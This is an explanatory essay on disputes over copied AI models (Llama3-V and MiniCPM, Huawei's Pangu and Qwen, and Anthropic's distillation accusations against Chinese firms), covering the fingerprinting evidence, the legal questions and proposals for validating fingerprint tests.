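On 29 May 2024 a three-person team, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images and had supposedly cost only $500 to train. Social media users soon noticed that its code closely resembled the code of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode (2024), some variables had new names, but Llama3-V used the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that the Chinese team had just introduced.

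SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* explains that both models were built on Meta's Llama 3. A test of their weights could therefore have found a relationship even if the students had never seen MiniCPM.

The most persuasive evidence of copying was that Llama3-V could read characters written on bamboo strips more than 2,200 years ago, and made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua team's model. The team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and had never published the data.

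Java Tech Enthusiast's *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, a republished summary of the evidence, gives results for 1,000 images of the strips. The two models gave identical answers on 87% of the images. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, with 182 of these on the same images. Some overlap is natural because many models get difficult images wrong. But the figures imply that both models were right on 752 images, so roughly 118 of the 870 identical answers must have been identical mistakes, which difficulty alone does not easily explain.

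The students first replied that their work predated MiniCPM and that they had reused only its tokenizer. On 3 June two of them apologised for not checking that the work was original, and withdrew the model. They said the third member of the team had written the code. Their apology ended the dispute, but it did not explain how Llama3-V came to have MiniCPM's abilities.

The unpublished data worked as an accidental fingerprint, and the code comparison supported the match. But MiniCPM was openly available, so the main complaint was plagiarism. An analyst quoted in Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) called such borrowing normal "as long as sources are properly credited".

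### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which argued that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means building a mixture-of-experts model from the weights of an ordinary one and training it further.

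HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, then compared how this spread changes from layer to layer in the two models. The correlations for four types of attention weight ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also found similar patterns among models known to be related, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from an earlier Qwen.

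Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July, saying it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Huawei also said its open-source components were properly licensed and marked, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Some commenters on Chinese forums objected that the spread of values in a model's weights was too crude a measure to show copying.

That objection goes too far, since the same measure detected 99.2% of derived models in LeaFBench. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) likewise found that models with a common base score highly on it, but also that scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. And 12 models form only 66 pairs. Even if the other 65 were all unrelated and none had matched, the false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%. HonestAGI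 had a serious reason to ask questions, but it had not shown how often its method would wrongly implicate a company.

*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is evidence that Huawei reused some code, which Huawei did not deny, but it is little evidence about whether it copied the weights. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model but requires them to keep such notices. If Huawei did start from Qwen's weights, it would be at fault mainly for failing to credit Alibaba and for claiming to have trained Pangu from scratch.

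HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. The published evidence does not settle the dispute. Nearly all of it comes from a fingerprint, so better fingerprint tests could help. MDIR, for example, calculates a p-value and can compare models that, like these two, differ in size and tokenizer. Huawei could also let an independent expert examine its training logs and early versions of the model.

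### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

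The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so a single account might have looked ordinary. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for coordination, such as accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar prompts at the same times. It then used network addresses, technical details of the requests and information from industry partners to identify the companies. Some request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

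No model fingerprint was involved. Anthropic uses the term "behavioral fingerprinting" for recognising suspicious patterns in customers' requests. This evidence can connect accounts to a company and show what they asked for, but not how much the answers contributed to any finished model. A watermark inherited from Claude might have helped show this, but Anthropic announced its text watermark only in August 2026, so the collected answers presumably carried no mark.

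Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic published only a summary, not the logs. The company says it responded by tightening account checks, building better detection tools and sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. Its complaint is about the fake accounts and violations of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Account records are much better evidence of these than a comparison of models would be.

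### What the law would ask

There is no settled case law on model fingerprints, and the accusers in these disputes made their cases in public statements. An American court would probably apply the same rules for expert evidence to a fingerprint as to a watermark. A test with a proven error rate, such as pairing internal units, would have a better chance of being admitted than a similarity score of 0.927 with no error rate.

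Trade secret law is the best fit for stolen weights. In the United States, the owner has to show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant obtained, disclosed or used it improperly. A fingerprint can help prove use, but the owner needs security records and access logs to prove the rest. Weights that anyone can download are no longer secret. US law allows independent development and reverse engineering, and European law has similar exceptions. A company accused of distillation might therefore argue that it was reverse engineering, although having used fake accounts would weaken that defence.

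In a copyright case, the owner first has to show that copyright protects the weights. This is uncertain, because software sets the weights during training and copyright generally requires human creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put four fictitious entries in its directory to catch copiers, and a competitor reprinted them. The US Supreme Court still ruled for the competitor, because the alphabetical listings were not original enough for copyright. Similarly, a model's owner could use secret prompts to prove that someone copied it and still have no copyright claim.

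A contract claim requires evidence of who accepted the terms and which term they broke. A model fingerprint might show that a customer used a licensed model in a forbidden product. It would help less against someone who received the weights from that customer and never accepted the terms.

#### Stolen weights under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats stolen weights mainly as a security problem. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the Code on marking content, gives more detail on how to secure weights and report their theft.

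The resulting records could help an owner show when and how a copy left the company. But neither the Act nor this code sets a fingerprint test for whether another company's model derives from stolen weights. An owner who wants compensation has to rely on other laws.

### What would settle the next dispute

A developer can run a blind trial on its own models, but the results would be more credible if a neutral laboratory ran the trial. The laboratory should include models trained separately on the same data and models with a common ancestor, since testers could mistake either for copies. It should also ask testers to identify which model in a related pair is the parent.

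Current reference sets are too small to show that a fingerprint test's false positive rate is below 0.1%. *TokenPrint* (2026) calibrates its test on 32 models from nine developer families, which form 496 pairs. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 independent pairs of unrelated models with no matches. The tester could train many small models to reach that number, then check the results on a few large ones.

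Courts, companies and researchers could then agree on maximum error rates, with a lower maximum for public accusations than for private enquiries. *Stemma* (2026), which describes another fingerprint test, warns that false positives can cause legal or reputational harm and that its scores should not be the only basis for enforcement.

A trusted register would hold dated commitments from owners and run the agreed test on a named suspect and on suitable control models. It should not search its whole collection for matches and make accusations based on the results. With 10,000 registered models and a false positive rate of 0.1% per comparison, a new model that copied none of them would match about ten by chance. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists chance matches in large registries among the problems that still need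 study.

Developers accused of theft should also be able to use the register. If they record hashes of early versions there while training a model, they can later show an independent expert how the model developed from random starting weights, without publishing the weights or the training data.
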